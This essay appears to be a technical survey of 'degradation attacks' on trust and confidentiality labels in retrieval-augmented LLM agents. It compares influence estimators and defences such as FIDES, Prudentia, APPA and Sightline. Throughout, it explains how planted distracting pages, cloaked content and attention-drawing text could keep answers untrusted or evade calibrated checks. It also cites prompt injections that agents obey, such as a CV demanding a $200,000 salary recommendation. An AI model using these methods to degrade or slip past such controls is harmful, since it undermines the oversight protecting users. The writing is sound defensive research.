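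It is less clear whether reasoning protects a model. Zhang and colleagues found that it helped against meaningless filler. When they prompted GPT-4.1 to reason step by step, its accuracy loss on the worst-hit tenth of MMLU-Pro questions fell from 19.7 to 6.4 points. Lee and colleagues found that with distractors in the prompt, longer reasoning was correlated with lower accuracy. Hard questions may cause both, so this doesn't prove that longer reasoning lowered accuracy.

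*Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that read images. Their wrong answers mentioned the distracting object much more often than their correct ones did, and models trained to reason mentioned it in wrong answers more often than the models they were built from. Extra reasoning may correct errors caused by noise but give a model more chances to mistake a plausible distractor for evidence, which would reconcile these results.

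The result of the influence test would also depend on what counts as the answer. A reasoning model may discuss the attacker's page at length, reject it and then give a clean final answer. The label can improve if the software scores only the final answer, but if it also scores the reasoning, every sentence about the rejected page adds foreign tokens. Siddiqui and colleagues used models that answered directly, so they did not have to choose which parts to score.

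Adding more distracting text can partly help the defender. Lee and colleagues added up to ten hard negatives to each question and found that the models' uncertainty about their own output rose steadily. This matters in the influence test because the test subtracts one perplexity from another. For example, the 20-token answer with one foreign token had a perplexity of 1.42 without the page. If the attacker's text also makes the model less sure of every token when it reads all the documents, so that each probability is 0.80 instead of 0.90, the perplexity with all the documents is 1.25. The rise is then only 0.17 and the label improves, so the attacker does best with a page that the model repeats confidently.

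Models may also copy text from a page simply because it is in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work on "contextual entrainment", in which a model gives a higher probability to any token already in its prompt, relevant or not. *The Intrusion Pathway* identifies attention heads, small components inside the model, whose attention to irrelevant text coincides with weaker support for the correct answer. Both effects could make a token from the distracting text more likely to appear in an answer. Neither study measured how much the perplexity rises when that text is removed, which determines whether a label improves.

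### What the attacker needs

The attacker must be able to write somewhere the system reads, but the system need not place much trust in that source. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), which presents a tool for auditing agents, assumes a "web-level attacker" who can publish pages, send emails or add entries to shared databases, but has no access to the model or its standing instructions. That attacker wants the agent to do something unauthorised, but another attacker could use the same access only to make the agent less useful.

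An attacker may need only one short document. In *DenialRAG* (2026), the attacker can add a single passage of at most 100 words to a collection, without seeing the search system, the model or the other documents. The passage names the correct answer and explicitly denies it. This attacker has to choose a particular wrong answer in advance and get the model to state it. An attacker who only wants to make answers less useful would succeed if the model hedged or included a stray detail.

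The system must then retrieve the page and show it to the model. An attacker who knows roughly what users ask can write about that subject, and the search software does some of the remaining work. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured how strongly a passage that does not contain the answer misleads a model. They told the model to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage did not answer the question, and defined the distracting effect of passage p on question q as

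DE_q(p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

which is the probability that the model answers anyway. Irrelevant passages near the top of the search results had a larger distracting effect than those further down. A second ranking step, which developers add to improve the results, made the irrelevant passages at the top more distracting still. The researchers argue that a passage good enough to fool the search system is also likely to fool the model.

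They also found that passages rated more distracting by this measure reduced accuracy more when the model also had the correct passage. A degradation attack creates the same situation, with a trusted document that contains the answer and an untrusted one that interferes. The models they tested had between 3 and 70 billion parameters and are now dated, but the models' scores for the same passages agreed closely, so an attacker could probably test a page on one model before using it against another.

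Amiraz and colleagues also had a model write four kinds of distracting passage: one on a closely related topic, one that answers the question for a hypothetical situation, one that mentions a wrong answer in order to deny it, and one that offers a wrong answer with a disclaimer. An attacker could use any of these. The last two need not contain a false statement, which would make them hard for a moderator to remove.

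Researchers who test search agents usually assume that the attacker already has a page in the results. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) replaces the top result, or the top three of ten, with planted content. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a benchmark that inserts one unreliable website into real search results. In practice, getting a new page to the top of a web search can be difficult, but planted content has much less competition in a mailbox or a small company wiki.

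According to the survey, text planted for a research agent "only needs to be read" and does not have to induce a click. The survey also notes that a website can recognise such agents by how they request pages and show them different text from what people see. Someone who later checks why an answer stayed untrusted might then find a harmless page.

The attacker does not need to include instructions, know the tolerance λ or see the agent's output. Knowing what the trusted documents contain would help, since the page has to add something they lack, but an invented detail will usually be enough. Some pages will keep the label low without any attacker. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) studies credible but misleading material as a background risk of the open web rather than as an attack, and an honest mistake would have the same effect on the influence test as a deliberate one.

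Also, an attacker can prevent a trusted label only if the answer would otherwise have received one. In the news dataset, the trusted article was sufficient for only about a fifth of the questions. The other answers depended on an untrusted article, so they would have been labeled untrusted even without an attack. The attacker has more to gain when every other document is trusted, because without the planted page the answer would have been trusted from the start. In both cases, the label can't fall lower than it would under the conservative rule.

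### Keeping an answer secret

The same test decides whether an answer can lose a confidentiality label. Suppose an employee asks an assistant for a product's launch date to email to a customer. The assistant reads a general document that gives the date and a secret one that gives the date and names a supplier. Its answer includes both the date and the supplier's name. The model would be unlikely to name the supplier if it had only the general document, so the answer stays secret and the software refuses to send it.

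To cause this, an attacker has to get distracting text into a document that the system treats as secret. A public web page is unlikely to work because it would normally carry the general label, and adding a general document to the prompt never makes the conservative label more restrictive.

An employee who is allowed to label files could keep answers secret by writing a plausible note on the subject and marking it secret. An outsider might do the same with an unlabelled document, because the software treats unlabelled documents as secret. For example, a supplier's upload or an attachment that enters the collection before anyone labels it could keep answers secret, even though its outside author knows everything in it. In a system that tracks both secrecy and trust, the most restrictive label is secret and untrusted, so one such file could restrict an answer in both ways.

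The attack on confidentiality labels depends on a label that is too strict. Such a label causes no leaks, so a developer who looks only for leaks would have little reason to notice it. An attack on the trust scale doesn't need a labeling mistake, because the attacker's page really is untrusted and the software labels it correctly.

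## Other ways to measure influence, and where they fail

Comparing perplexities with and without the untrusted documents is one way to estimate influence, and other researchers have built estimators that need less compute or are more accurate. A more accurate estimator could remove unnecessary labels that come from pages the model ignored, but it would not stop a degradation attack in which the page changed the answer.

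### Removing inputs

The simplest way to estimate influence, called leave-one-out, is to delete one document or sentence, measure how far the probability of the finished answer falls, and restore the text before deleting the next. This requires running the model once for every input. *AttriBoT* (2024) tests shortcuts, such as scoring with a smaller model, but the smaller models' scores matched the original model's less closely.

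Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove many inputs at once. In each round, the software keeps or deletes every source at random and records the probability p of the original answer. After a few dozen rounds, it fits a linear model to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here vⱼ is 1 if source j was present and 0 if it was missing, and the fitted weight wⱼ is that source's influence score. The fitting method pushes most weights to zero, which works because a statement usually depends on only a few sources. In one example, 32 rounds were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

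The software has to fit a new linear model for every answer. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) describes AT2, which avoids this by learning once how much weight to give each of the language model's attention heads, so that the weighted attention predicts the effect of removing a source.

### Attention and gradients

At every position in the text, an attention head gives each earlier token a weight between 0 and 1, which determines how much of that token's information the head passes on. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses these weights to protect an agent. The agent drafts its next message, a small open model computes attention scores for the draft, and a trained network predicts which parts of the conversation the draft depended on. The software joins the labels of those parts, masks everything with a more restrictive label than the joined one, and has the agent rewrite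 the message.

The rewriting prevents a wrong estimate from causing a breach, as the second answer does in Siddiqui and colleagues' method. But the agent writes its draft with the attacker's page in view, so distracting content can spoil the estimate as before. The network was also right only 81% of the time on test data.

Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, measure how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in the input. A model turns each token into a list of numbers before processing it. The method estimates how much the probabilities of the next token would move if those numbers changed slightly for one passage. It combines gradients, which are rates of change, with Fisher information, which measures how sharply a probability distribution responds to a change in its parameters. If M is the matrix that combines the two and τ is the size of the change, the flow from the passage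 is

½ log det(I + τM)

In an example from Štorek and colleagues, an applicant's CV contains an instruction to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000, and the agent obeys. Their method attributes 82 bits of flow to that instruction and 27 to the employer's actual criteria. Their proof that the measure does not understate the flow holds only in the limit of very small changes.

### Second models and repeated runs

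A second model can also judge which inputs mattered. Zhong and colleagues tried this as an alternative to attention. On 37 tasks involving private data, their system asked the user for an unnecessary confirmation in 3 cases with the judge and 6 with the attention network, compared with 11 for a system that always asks.

The judge chooses before the agent writes its message, so it can only assess which parts look relevant. Distracting content is on topic, so a judge might well select it even if the agent would have ignored it. A judge that sees the finished output avoids this problem but can be expensive. Štorek and colleagues had GPT-5.5 pick out the influential tokens. It separated harmful runs from harmless ones less well on average than their own method, and it cost about nine times as much.

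*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) looks for the cause of a tool call. When an agent proposes a call, the software repeats that step with the same history, but rewrites the outside text to keep its facts and weaken anything that works as a command. If the agent no longer makes roughly the same call, the software blocks the original call. Across four models, standard injections never succeeded, and the agents lost about 3% of their utility. Injections optimised against the defence succeeded 6.6% of the time on Gemini 2.5.

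The rewriting would probably leave the article about the New York recount in place, and the agent would act on the wrong figure. Distracting content is therefore unlikely to make this defence block anything, but the defence also doesn't ensure that the data behind an action is trusted. He et al. explicitly exclude attacks that only change what the agent writes, such as one that biases its review of a paper.

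NeuroTaint, the auditing tool in *Ghost in the Agent*, first checks whether an action contains text similar in meaning to an untrusted source. If it doesn't, NeuroTaint replaces the source with neutral content and checks whether the agent would still have taken the action. The second check catches a poisoned search result that makes the agent call a different tool without copying any text. On 400 test scenarios, 92.1% of the flows NeuroTaint reported were real, and it found 93.5% of the real ones. But it works on logs after the agent has finished, so it can't make an answer usable when the agent needs it.

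### Reading without using

*Sightline* presents a tool of the same name, the most thorough attempt so far to remove unnecessary labels. The researchers studied places where ordinary programs fill in a prompt template and send it to a model. They count an input as used if the output visibly reflects its content or a decision based on it. They call an input a "spurious flow" if it is not used but the output still receives its label.

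The method starts from a fact about transformers, the design behind most LLMs: attention is the only operation that moves information from one position in the text to another. For a single attention head, the paper proves that

‖∂oₜ/∂hₛ‖ ≤ aₜₛ · cₜₛ

The left side is how much the head's output at position t responds to a small change at an earlier position s. On the right, aₜₛ is the attention weight and cₜₛ is a factor that depends on the model and the text. If the weight is zero, a small change at s does not affect the head's output at t. The proof extends to a stack of layers, so attention sets an upper limit on how strongly an input can affect the output.

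Attention to a piece of text sets no lower limit on that text's influence. A head multiplies whatever it reads by learned matrices, which can reduce it to nothing, and another head can cancel anything that remains. In one of the paper's examples, a prompt contains a query and a delimiter, a marker that separates parts of the text. The model reads both, but only the query determines the answer. A defence that kept the label of everything the model read would therefore keep too many labels.

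A very small attention weight doesn't rule out influence either, because the bound covers only small changes. The paper constructs a head that gives an input a weight of about two billionths, even though replacing that input would flip the output. None of the 11,746 real flows the researchers examined in the model Qwen3-8B looked like this.

The tool therefore learns from examples which patterns of attention indicate use. For each head, it records the average and peak attention to an input, and the input's share of the attention to the whole prompt. Qwen3-8B has 1,152 heads, so each input gets 3,456 numbers. A logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, combines them into one score. In the example above, the query scored +5.7 and the delimiter −6.7.

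### Choosing how many flows to miss

The tool drops a label when the score falls below a cut-off. If the cut-off is too high, the tool will drop labels from inputs that did affect the output. It sets the cut-off using conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns any score into a decision with a known error rate.

A developer who wants to miss at most 1% of real flows can set a cut-off using labelled examples from 999 groups of related software projects. The developer draws one real flow from each group, sorts the 999 scores and uses the tenth lowest as the cut-off. If a new flow comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the chance that it falls below the cut-off is at most 10 in 1,000.

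The researchers tested this on four open models with prompts from 2,103 groups of projects that were new to the classifier. With the target set at 1%, the tool missed about 1% of real flows and removed 43.9% to 65.6% of the spurious ones, depending on the model. The best alternative for each model removed between 22.4% and 37.7%. When the calibration examples came from a different collection of projects, the tool still removed 43.8% to 60.1%.

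In a test with an agent based on Qwen3-8B and a looser target of 5%, it removed half of the label creep. A policy that blocked consequential actions with untrusted labels still stopped all 34 actions that carried out an attack.

Halving the number of unnecessary labels can still leave an answer untrusted, because one remaining untrusted label is enough. If an answer has three unused untrusted inputs and the tool independently drops each label with a probability of one half, it drops all three only 12.5% of the time. An attacker might therefore succeed by adding many unused pages. Obvious noise, such as the bread recipe, may be easier to dismiss than the inputs in this test, so the tool could do better in practice. The perplexity test removes all the untrusted documents together, so the number of pages matters less.

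The comparison with other methods also calls for caution. An LLM invented plausible inputs for the prompts because real ones were not available at that scale, and three LLMs supplied the reference judgements. The researchers wrote their own versions of all the rival methods.

### Copied text and confident answers

Leave-one-out fails when the same content appears more than once. Suppose two untrusted pages both give New York's population as 7.6 million, and the model repeats that figure. Deleting either page leaves the other, so the answer stays just as likely and both pages appear to have had no influence. Software that relied on this result would drop both labels and mark the false figure as trusted.

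ContextCite is more likely to detect the pages' influence, because its random deletions sometimes remove both pages. The perplexity test avoids this failure altogether by removing every untrusted page at once.

Gradients fail to measure influence when the model is confident. If the model gives its chosen token a probability p, the gradient of that token's log-probability contains a factor of 1 − p. At p = 0.999, this factor shrinks the gradient a thousandfold, even if the input alone determined the answer. For example, when an email makes a model reply "urgent" with near certainty, the gradient can be almost zero because a slight change to the email would not change the reply, even though a different email would have produced a different reply. Fisher information shrinks for the same reason. Such confident answers are common. For one in five of its outputs, Qwen3-8B left less than 1% of the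 probability to other tokens.

*Sightline* measured both failures. The first two columns of results below show how often each method ranked a used input above an unused one, where 50% is chance. The last column shows how many spurious flows each method removed when set to miss about 1% of real flows. The ranges cover the four models.

| Method | Text with two extra copies | Most confident fifth of outputs | Spurious flows removed |
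|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 54.0–68.8% | 84.2–88.9% | 13.2–18.9% |
| ContextCite | 64.9–90.4% | 89.4–90.2% | 14.6–18.8% |
| RTBAS (attention) | 84.2–98.7% | 82.8–88.5% | 14.7–29.4% |
| AT2 | 88.2–99.6% | 87.9–89.4% | 1.1–37.7% |
| GIF | 62.6–73.7% | 62.5–75.3% | 0.6–12.1% |
| Sightline | 99.0–100.0% | 90.9–96.0% | 43.9–65.6% |

Both failures make influence look smaller than it was, which hurts availability as well as security. A defender who can tolerate a miss rate of only 1% has to lower the cut-off until it catches the real flows with scores near zero. That cut-off also catches most of the inputs the model never used, so label creep returns. This is why the Fisher-based method removes so few spurious flows in the last column.

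### When the model used the page

Even a perfect estimator of influence would not prevent most of the degradation attack, because the untrusted label is correct whenever the attacker's page influenced the answer.

| Untrusted page in the New York search | Answer | Label with a perfect estimate |
|---|---|---|
| bread recipe | 8.4 million | trusted |
| recount article, which the model ignores | 8.4 million | trusted |
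| recount article, which the model mentions | 8.4 million, though one source gives 7.6 million | untrusted |
| page that repeats the trusted figure | 8.4 million | depends on the definition of influence |

An experiment by Zhong and colleagues shows the same limit without any attacker. One group of AgentDojo tasks takes place in the workplace chat program Slack, and many of them require the agent to read an untrusted website and act on what it finds. The agent completed 33% of the Slack tasks with the attention network and 22% with the judge, less than half its average across all tasks. The researchers regard tasks that rely on untrusted websites as inherently unsafe without a user's confirmation, which their test did not simulate. A more accurate screener would not have helped where the task depended on the website.

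A more sensitive estimator of influence can even make the attack easier. The perplexity test may pass a long answer that contains one unexpected token, but an estimator that detected every such token would give the attacker more ways to keep the answer untrusted.

The last row of the table concerns what counts as influence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish sources that caused a statement from sources that support it. Support from the trusted page is usually enough for a trusted label under the perplexity test, but the untrusted label stays under the definition in *Sightline* because the answer reflects both pages.

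If a defence used that definition, an attacker could copy true sentences from trusted sources onto an untrusted page. The copy would not have to mislead the model or change a word of the answer. Nobody seems to have tried this, but in the experiment with duplicated text, the tool almost always recognised that the original passage had been used, even with two copies elsewhere in the prompt.

### What the calibration promises

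The 1% guarantee assumes that new calls are exchangeable with the calibration examples, meaning that shuffling the two together wouldn't change the statistics. An attacker can break this assumption by writing a page unlike anything in the calibration set. The method tolerated an ordinary change of data when tested on a second collection of projects, but those prompts weren't written to defeat it. In the agent test, the researchers calibrated the tool on other runs from the same benchmark, so the calibration and test runs contained the same kinds of attack.

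The guarantee also holds only on average. A tool that misses 1% of flows overall could miss nearly all of them in one program, and an attacker could look for that program. In an analysis with a target miss rate of 5%, Sightline missed 10.1% of real flows in the most confident fifth of outputs. The researchers suggest calibrating each confidence level separately, which brought the miss rate within the target for all five groups.

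For a degradation attack, the larger gap is that the guarantee limits missed flows but not the number of unused inputs that keep their labels. The conservative rule never drops a label, so it meets any target for missed flows but still leaves every mixed answer untrusted.

An attacker could therefore write text that draws the model's attention without affecting the answer, hoping to keep the text's score above the cut-off. They might be able to practise on an open model, since the paper found that one model's attention predicted use in another model's calls about as well as that other model's own attention did. It is unknown whether anyone could write such text reliably.

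The attackers in these papers have goals other than denial of service. The attack tests in *Sightline* use prompt injection, and Štorek and colleagues test prompt injection and privacy leaks. He and colleagues assume an attacker who wants the agent to carry out a malicious task, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues consider poisoned text that controls the model's response. Zhong and colleagues come closest when they note that a screener can mark text as untrusted unnecessarily and burden the user with confirmations. But they treat this as an ordinary error, and their attack model includes only goals that depend on the side effects of tool calls.

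## What a low label costs an agent, and how the loss can be limited

A user who only wants to read the answer about New York loses nothing if the answer stays labeled untrusted. Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as harmless, so their software checks labels only before tool calls. The label becomes a problem when the agent tries to act on the answer.

Suppose the user wants the population entered in a company database. Before the agent calls the database tool, the software looks at one label for the decision to make the call and another for each piece of data in it. In the notation of Kolluri and colleagues, the call passes if

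ℓ ⊑ π_f and ℓᵢ ⊑ πᵢ for every argument i

where ℓ is the label of the decision, ℓᵢ is the label of argument i, and π_f and πᵢ are the most restrictive labels that the tool's policy accepts. If the policy accepts only trusted figures, πᵢ is T. The figure's label is U, so the software refuses the call.

Tools that send data out have a looser rule. Kolluri and colleagues let the agent send data if the decision to send it was trusted or if every recipient is already allowed to read it. An untrusted page in the conversation can therefore block an email of internal sales figures to a customer, but not the same email to a colleague who is allowed to see them.

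The damage can outlast the conversation. If the answer goes into a store that serves other users, which Siddiqui and colleagues call a semantic cache, an untrusted label limits how it can be used later. When a tool saves data, Costa and colleagues' software labels the saved copy at least as restrictively as everything that went into it. If a policy did let the agent save the untrusted figure, the record would still be untrusted next month, even if the attacker's page had dropped out of the search results by then.

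The software can abandon a refused call or ask the user to approve it. Kolluri and colleagues measure the burden of asking. They count the calls in each run that break the policy and assume that a person would approve all of them. If vᵢ is this count for task i, and there are n tasks, then

TCR@k = (1/n) · |{i : the agent completes task i and vᵢ ≤ k}|

is the share of tasks that the agent completes with at most k approvals each. TCR@0 is therefore what it completes alone.

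Suppose an agent completes 50 of 100 tasks alone, 30 more with one approval and 10 with several. An attacker's pages keep the answer untrusted in 20 of the first 50 tasks, and each of those ends in one restricted call that the user must approve. TCR@0 falls from 50% to 30%, but TCR@1 stays at 80%. The agent can still complete the same tasks, but the user has 20 more requests to read. Costa and colleagues warn that such requests lead to confirmation fatigue and social engineering, so some of the harm may come later, when a tired user approves a call they should have refused.

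### Hiding untrusted text from the planner

Costa and colleagues designed an agent called FIDES that keeps untrusted text away from its planner, the model that chooses the next tool call. After each call, FIDES compares the label of every item in the result with the conversation's label. If an item's label is more restrictive, FIDES stores the item's text in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name, so the conversation keeps its label.

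For example, suppose a user asks the agent to send the three latest emails to a colleague on Slack. The planner calls the email tool, receives the name #read_emails_0 in place of the emails' text, and passes that name to the messaging tool. The software replaces the name with the text just before it makes the call. The planner chose the tool and the recipient without seeing the emails, so those choices are trusted even though the message is not. A policy can require a trusted recipient and still allow untrusted message text.

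If the user wants a summary, the planner can pass the variable to a quarantined model, which has no tools and whose output goes into another variable. Sometimes the planner's next step depends on what the text contains, as when the user asks it to book a meeting if any of the emails requests one. The planner then has the quarantined model answer only yes or no, and reads the answer. A second query extracts the date and participants into a variable for the calendar tool. FIDES can record each piece of data's type in its label, so a developer can allow actions that depend on an untrusted yes or no, which carries a single bit, and forbid actions that depend on untrusted free text.

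The planner can also open a variable and read all of it, but this makes the whole conversation untrusted.

Distracting content has no special effect on the labels here, because FIDES never tests whether content had any influence. It hides the recount article and the bread recipe alike. But the quarantined model still reads the article, so the summary it writes may be wrong. Similarly, a plausible email cancelling the meeting could change a yes to a no. An attacker might also write something so ambiguous that the planner decides to open the variable, although Costa and colleagues did not test this.

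The table compares FIDES with a basic agent that puts every tool result straight into the conversation. It gives the percentage of AgentDojo user tasks that each agent completed using GPT-4o.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no label checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, no label checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
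| FIDES, label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |
| FIDES, label checks, under attack | 64.0 | 37.9 | 56.9 | 41.9 |

The checks halved the basic agent's average completion rate across the four environments, from 84% to 42%. FIDES reached 50% with the checks on, 34 points below the unprotected agent. About 24 of those points were lost even with the checks off, largely because GPT-4o used the variables inconsistently. With the reasoning model o1, that part of the gap shrank to 6.3 points. A current model would probably lose little to the variables, so most of the remaining loss would come from the policy.

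The policy reduces the agent's usefulness most on tasks where it has to act on what untrusted text says. Costa and colleagues count more than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks as this kind, compared with 5% of the workspace tasks and 10% of the travel tasks. Many banking tasks involve reading a file and following its instructions, but once the planner has read the file, the software blocks the payment, as intended.

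Coarse labels made the results somewhat worse. The researchers marked a data field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack uses it, so every email body was untrusted, whoever sent it. In one task, the agent could not return the right password reset link because it could not tell trusted senders from untrusted ones. A company that authenticates senders could avoid some of these losses.

With the checks on, none of the injections truly succeeded against FIDES, and its average completion rate was almost the same as without an attack. But all the attacks tried to hijack the agent. An attacker who only wanted the quarantined model to write bad summaries would have been less constrained. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can manipulate that model's output.

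### How labels spread between agents

When several agents share a task, a restrictive label can pass from one to another along with the text. Gregory and colleagues built a simulator, with no language model or attacker, to measure how much the arrangement of the agents matters. In the main experiments, a task consists of 20 tool calls, some of which need the output of others. The simulator divides the calls at random among five agents. Some calls bring in a restrictive label. Any agent that receives or relays labelled text takes on the label and never loses it.

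The researchers define utility loss as

loss = (calls that introduce the restrictive label or run under it) / (all calls)

When four of 20 calls are labelled, the loss is at least 20% in any arrangement. The researchers therefore also calculate the excess loss, which is the loss minus the loss the same task would have if every agent could pass its results directly to the agents that need them.

With four labelled calls, the excess was about 5 calls in 100 for a star, in which a central agent relays all messages. It was about 4 for a hierarchy with managers and a supervisor, and 3 for a ring. A mesh, where every agent can contact every other, had essentially none. The star's central agent has no tools of its own, so the excess there must come from relaying. After it passes on one labelled result, everything it relays next carries the label too.

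Layouts with a higher density, the share of possible direct links that exist, tended to lose less utility because a direct link bypasses the agents in between. The rank correlation between density and utility loss was −0.96, close to a perfect ordering, though across only nine layouts.

Monitoring direct links takes resources, and a mesh of five agents has 10 links while a mesh of 20 has 190. Gregory and colleagues suggest that a sparser random network can nearly match a mesh, such as one that includes each link with a probability of 30%. But the five-agent network they generated at that setting had 70% of the possible links, so it is weak evidence for sparse designs.

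Spreading the work over more agents, up to 20, also reduced the loss, because each agent's memory is a separate compartment. Giving the labelled tools to a few agents rather than scattering them reduced it too. The labels in the simulator represent sensitive data, but trust labels combine by the same rule, so a developer could reasonably have one agent do all the reading on the open web.

In these percentages, a call counts as lost if it runs under a restrictive label, even if the policy would have allowed it, so they are not failure rates. The simulator also places the labelled calls at random, whereas an attacker would look for the place where a label spreads furthest, such as a source whose contents pass through the central agent early in the task. An attack could therefore cause more lost calls than these averages. Because even the ideal layout loses calls, Gregory and colleagues conclude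 that system design is not enough and that developers also need a safe way to remove labels.

### Answering from trusted documents only

Retrieving only trusted documents is the simplest remedy when the developer knows in advance that the next step needs trusted data. This keeps the attacker's page away from the model, but it also excludes every legitimate untrusted page, including one that correctly reports that a trusted figure is out of date. If no trusted document contains the answer, the model has to refuse or guess.

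If nobody yet knows how the answer will be used, the system could write two versions: a full answer from all the documents, which is untrusted, and a second answer from only the trusted documents, which is trusted whatever the influence test would have decided. In the New York example, the user would read the full answer, which gives the population as 8.4 million and mentions that one source says 7.6 million. The agent would take the 8.4 million from the second answer and enter it in the database.

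Giving two answers stops the degradation attack as Siddiqui and colleagues describe it, because the attacker's page can spoil only the full answer. They compare their own method with secure multi-execution, an older technique in which a computer runs a program once for each security level and gives each run only the data permitted at that level. Giving two answers would apply that technique directly, without a test to decide whether the second run is worth having. It would take one extra run of the model, which is less than the influence test needs.

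It would also give up the test's main benefit, a sign of whether the trusted documents were enough. Without that sign, the agent might act on a fluent guess that had been labeled trusted. The software could give a model only the question and the trusted documents, then ask whether the documents contain the answer. The attacker could not influence this check, but the model could still be mistaken. None of these papers tests such a design.

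### Raising the tolerance

A developer can also keep the influence test and raise λ, the increase in perplexity that the test allows. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest a system that adjusts λ as it runs, allowing a greater loss of quality when it needs a better label. A higher λ makes the attack harder without weakening the protection, because the model writes the new answer from the permitted documents alone, but more answers will omit something that mattered.

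Short answers show how high that price can be. Suppose an answer has five tokens, one of which comes from the attacker's page, and take the same probabilities as in the earlier examples. The rise in perplexity is

(0.88⁴ × 0.01)^(−1/5) − 1/0.90 ≈ 1.67

so λ would have to be at least 1.67 for the label to improve. In the example where the trusted page listed New York's boroughs but not its population, the rise was only 1.50. A tolerance high enough to defeat the attack would pass that answer too, and the user would get a guess in place of a figure that really did come from the untrusted page.

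No setting of λ can separate the two cases, because in both the trusted documents fail to predict what the model wrote. If λ were infinite, every label would pass, and the system would always generate a first answer, discard it, and return the trusted-only answer. A developer considering a very high tolerance may as well have the system generate two answers and show the user both.

### Asking someone to vouch for the text

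Endorsement means raising the trust label of data because someone with authority has accepted it. Siddiqui and colleagues' method allows this indirectly, when a trusted document repeats the untrusted claim. Kolluri and colleagues let the user endorse data on request in Prudentia, an agent they built on FIDES.

The Prudentia planner has access to the label of its conversation and the policy of each tool. Before it opens a variable, it has to explain why it needs to and list the calls it plans to make afterwards. It can then either ask the user to endorse the text, which keeps the conversation trusted, or read the text without asking, which makes the conversation untrusted. The second option is better if no restricted call will follow, because it saves the user an interruption.

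Endorsement saves the most work when one text leads to many actions. In Kolluri and colleagues' example, an email lists ten tasks that each need a restricted tool. The user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate calls. On AgentDojo, Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks without human help than FIDES did, and reduced total interventions by a factor of up to 1.9.

Kolluri and colleagues measured this without an attacker and assumed that the user would say yes. Under attack, the ten approvals have an advantage because the user sees each action before it happens. A single endorsement covers the whole email, including any line the user overlooked. The planner then reads that line in a trusted conversation. Distracting content is especially hard to endorse safely because the user has to judge whether a plausible claim is true. If they endorse the recount article, an attack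 that would otherwise only have delayed the agent puts a false figure in the database.

Automatic endorsement has the same weakness. Costa and colleagues mention that a system might mark a document as trusted if a prompt injection classifier finds nothing in it. The recount article contains no instructions, so it would probably pass, and its false figure could then appear in trusted answers. Endorsement would restore availability but remove the protection the label was meant to provide.

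Declassification, the equivalent for secrets, gives data a less restrictive confidentiality label so that more people may see it. A user needs it when someone has marked a harmless note as secret and the agent can no longer email a launch date to a customer. Kolluri and colleagues left it out of Prudentia because whether private information may be released depends on who will receive it and why. They prefer to ask the user about each call.

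A model can make some of these decisions, if the developer accepts its mistakes. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* proposes a defence in which an isolated model compares the protected records with the text that the agent is about to release. With this defence, the agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% with the best of the other defences tested.

### Restoring permissions one step at a time

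A person who had read one doubtful page would look for better sources. For an agent under the conservative rule, this cannot help. *APPA* includes a short proof. If the agent's label is (R, t), for its permitted readers and level of trust, and it reads something with the label (R′, t′), its own label becomes

(R ∩ R′, min(t, t′))

Neither part can grow. Because t is a minimum, once it is "suspicious" it stays that way no matter how many trusted pages the agent reads afterwards. In Siddiqui and colleagues' method, another trusted source can help, because the model writes a new answer without the doubtful page. APPA, the system the paper describes, instead keeps the page in the agent's history, along with the conservative label.

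APPA therefore gives the agent a list of permitted ways forward whenever it refuses a call. For a call that needs more trust than the conversation has, there are three:

- An authority, which may be a person, a fixed rule or another model, approves that exact call once. The label of the conversation does not change, so the next call needs its own approval.
- A registered program replaces the data with a cleaned version, for example by removing personal details, and gives the result the label that the developer chose beforehand.
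- If a tool returned data without a label, a registered check assigns one, up to a limit that the developer has set.

The agent can also avoid the problem by reading the page in a child branch, a temporary copy of the conversation. The child starts with the parent's label, and anything it reads affects only the child's label. Before the child starts, the parent fixes the form of the result, such as a ticket number and one of four severity levels. The form may include yes-or-no values, numbers within limits and choices from a fixed list, but no free text. If the child reads something useless, the agent discards the branch and the parent's label stays as it was.

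A result in the right form can still be false. If the parent requests the population of New York as a whole number below 20 million, a child that has read the recount article can return 7,600,000. According to the paper, checking the form does not make the content true, and the developer must decide whether to treat such a result as trusted. If the developer decides against it, the parent becomes untrusted when it accepts the result, and the attack succeeds. A branch also cannot undo its tools' actions outside the conversation, such as sending an email.

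The researchers tested APPA on 20 simulated office tasks with three recent models. It completed between 87% and 91% of them, and no attack succeeded in 600 runs. They then removed parts of the system from the agent based on GPT-5.6 Luna. Its completion rate fell from 88% to 35% without the suggested ways forward, and to 56.5% without child branches. The attacks still failed in both cases.

The same researchers wrote these tasks to exercise APPA's own mechanisms, which favours it. On an existing benchmark, AgentThreatBench, APPA completed between 64.2% and 76.7% of tasks, again without a successful attack. With one model and ordinary prompts, a simpler setup based on FIDES completed 72.5% of tasks to APPA's 64.2%, although one attack in 120 runs succeeded against the simpler setup. The attacks in both tests tried to make agents do or reveal something, so neither test measured the effect of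 a distracting page that ties up the agent in branches and approvals.

### When only an untrusted source has the answer

Suppose a new supplier emails an invoice and the user asks an agent to pay it. The account number appears only in the invoice. An attacker who wants to delay the payment sends an equally plausible email saying that the supplier has changed banks and giving another number.

If the software retrieves only trusted documents, the agent has no invoice to pay. An answer based only on those documents would have no account number, or an invented one, and raising λ has the same result. A child branch can return an account number in the correct format, but both account numbers have that format, so it doesn't distinguish them.

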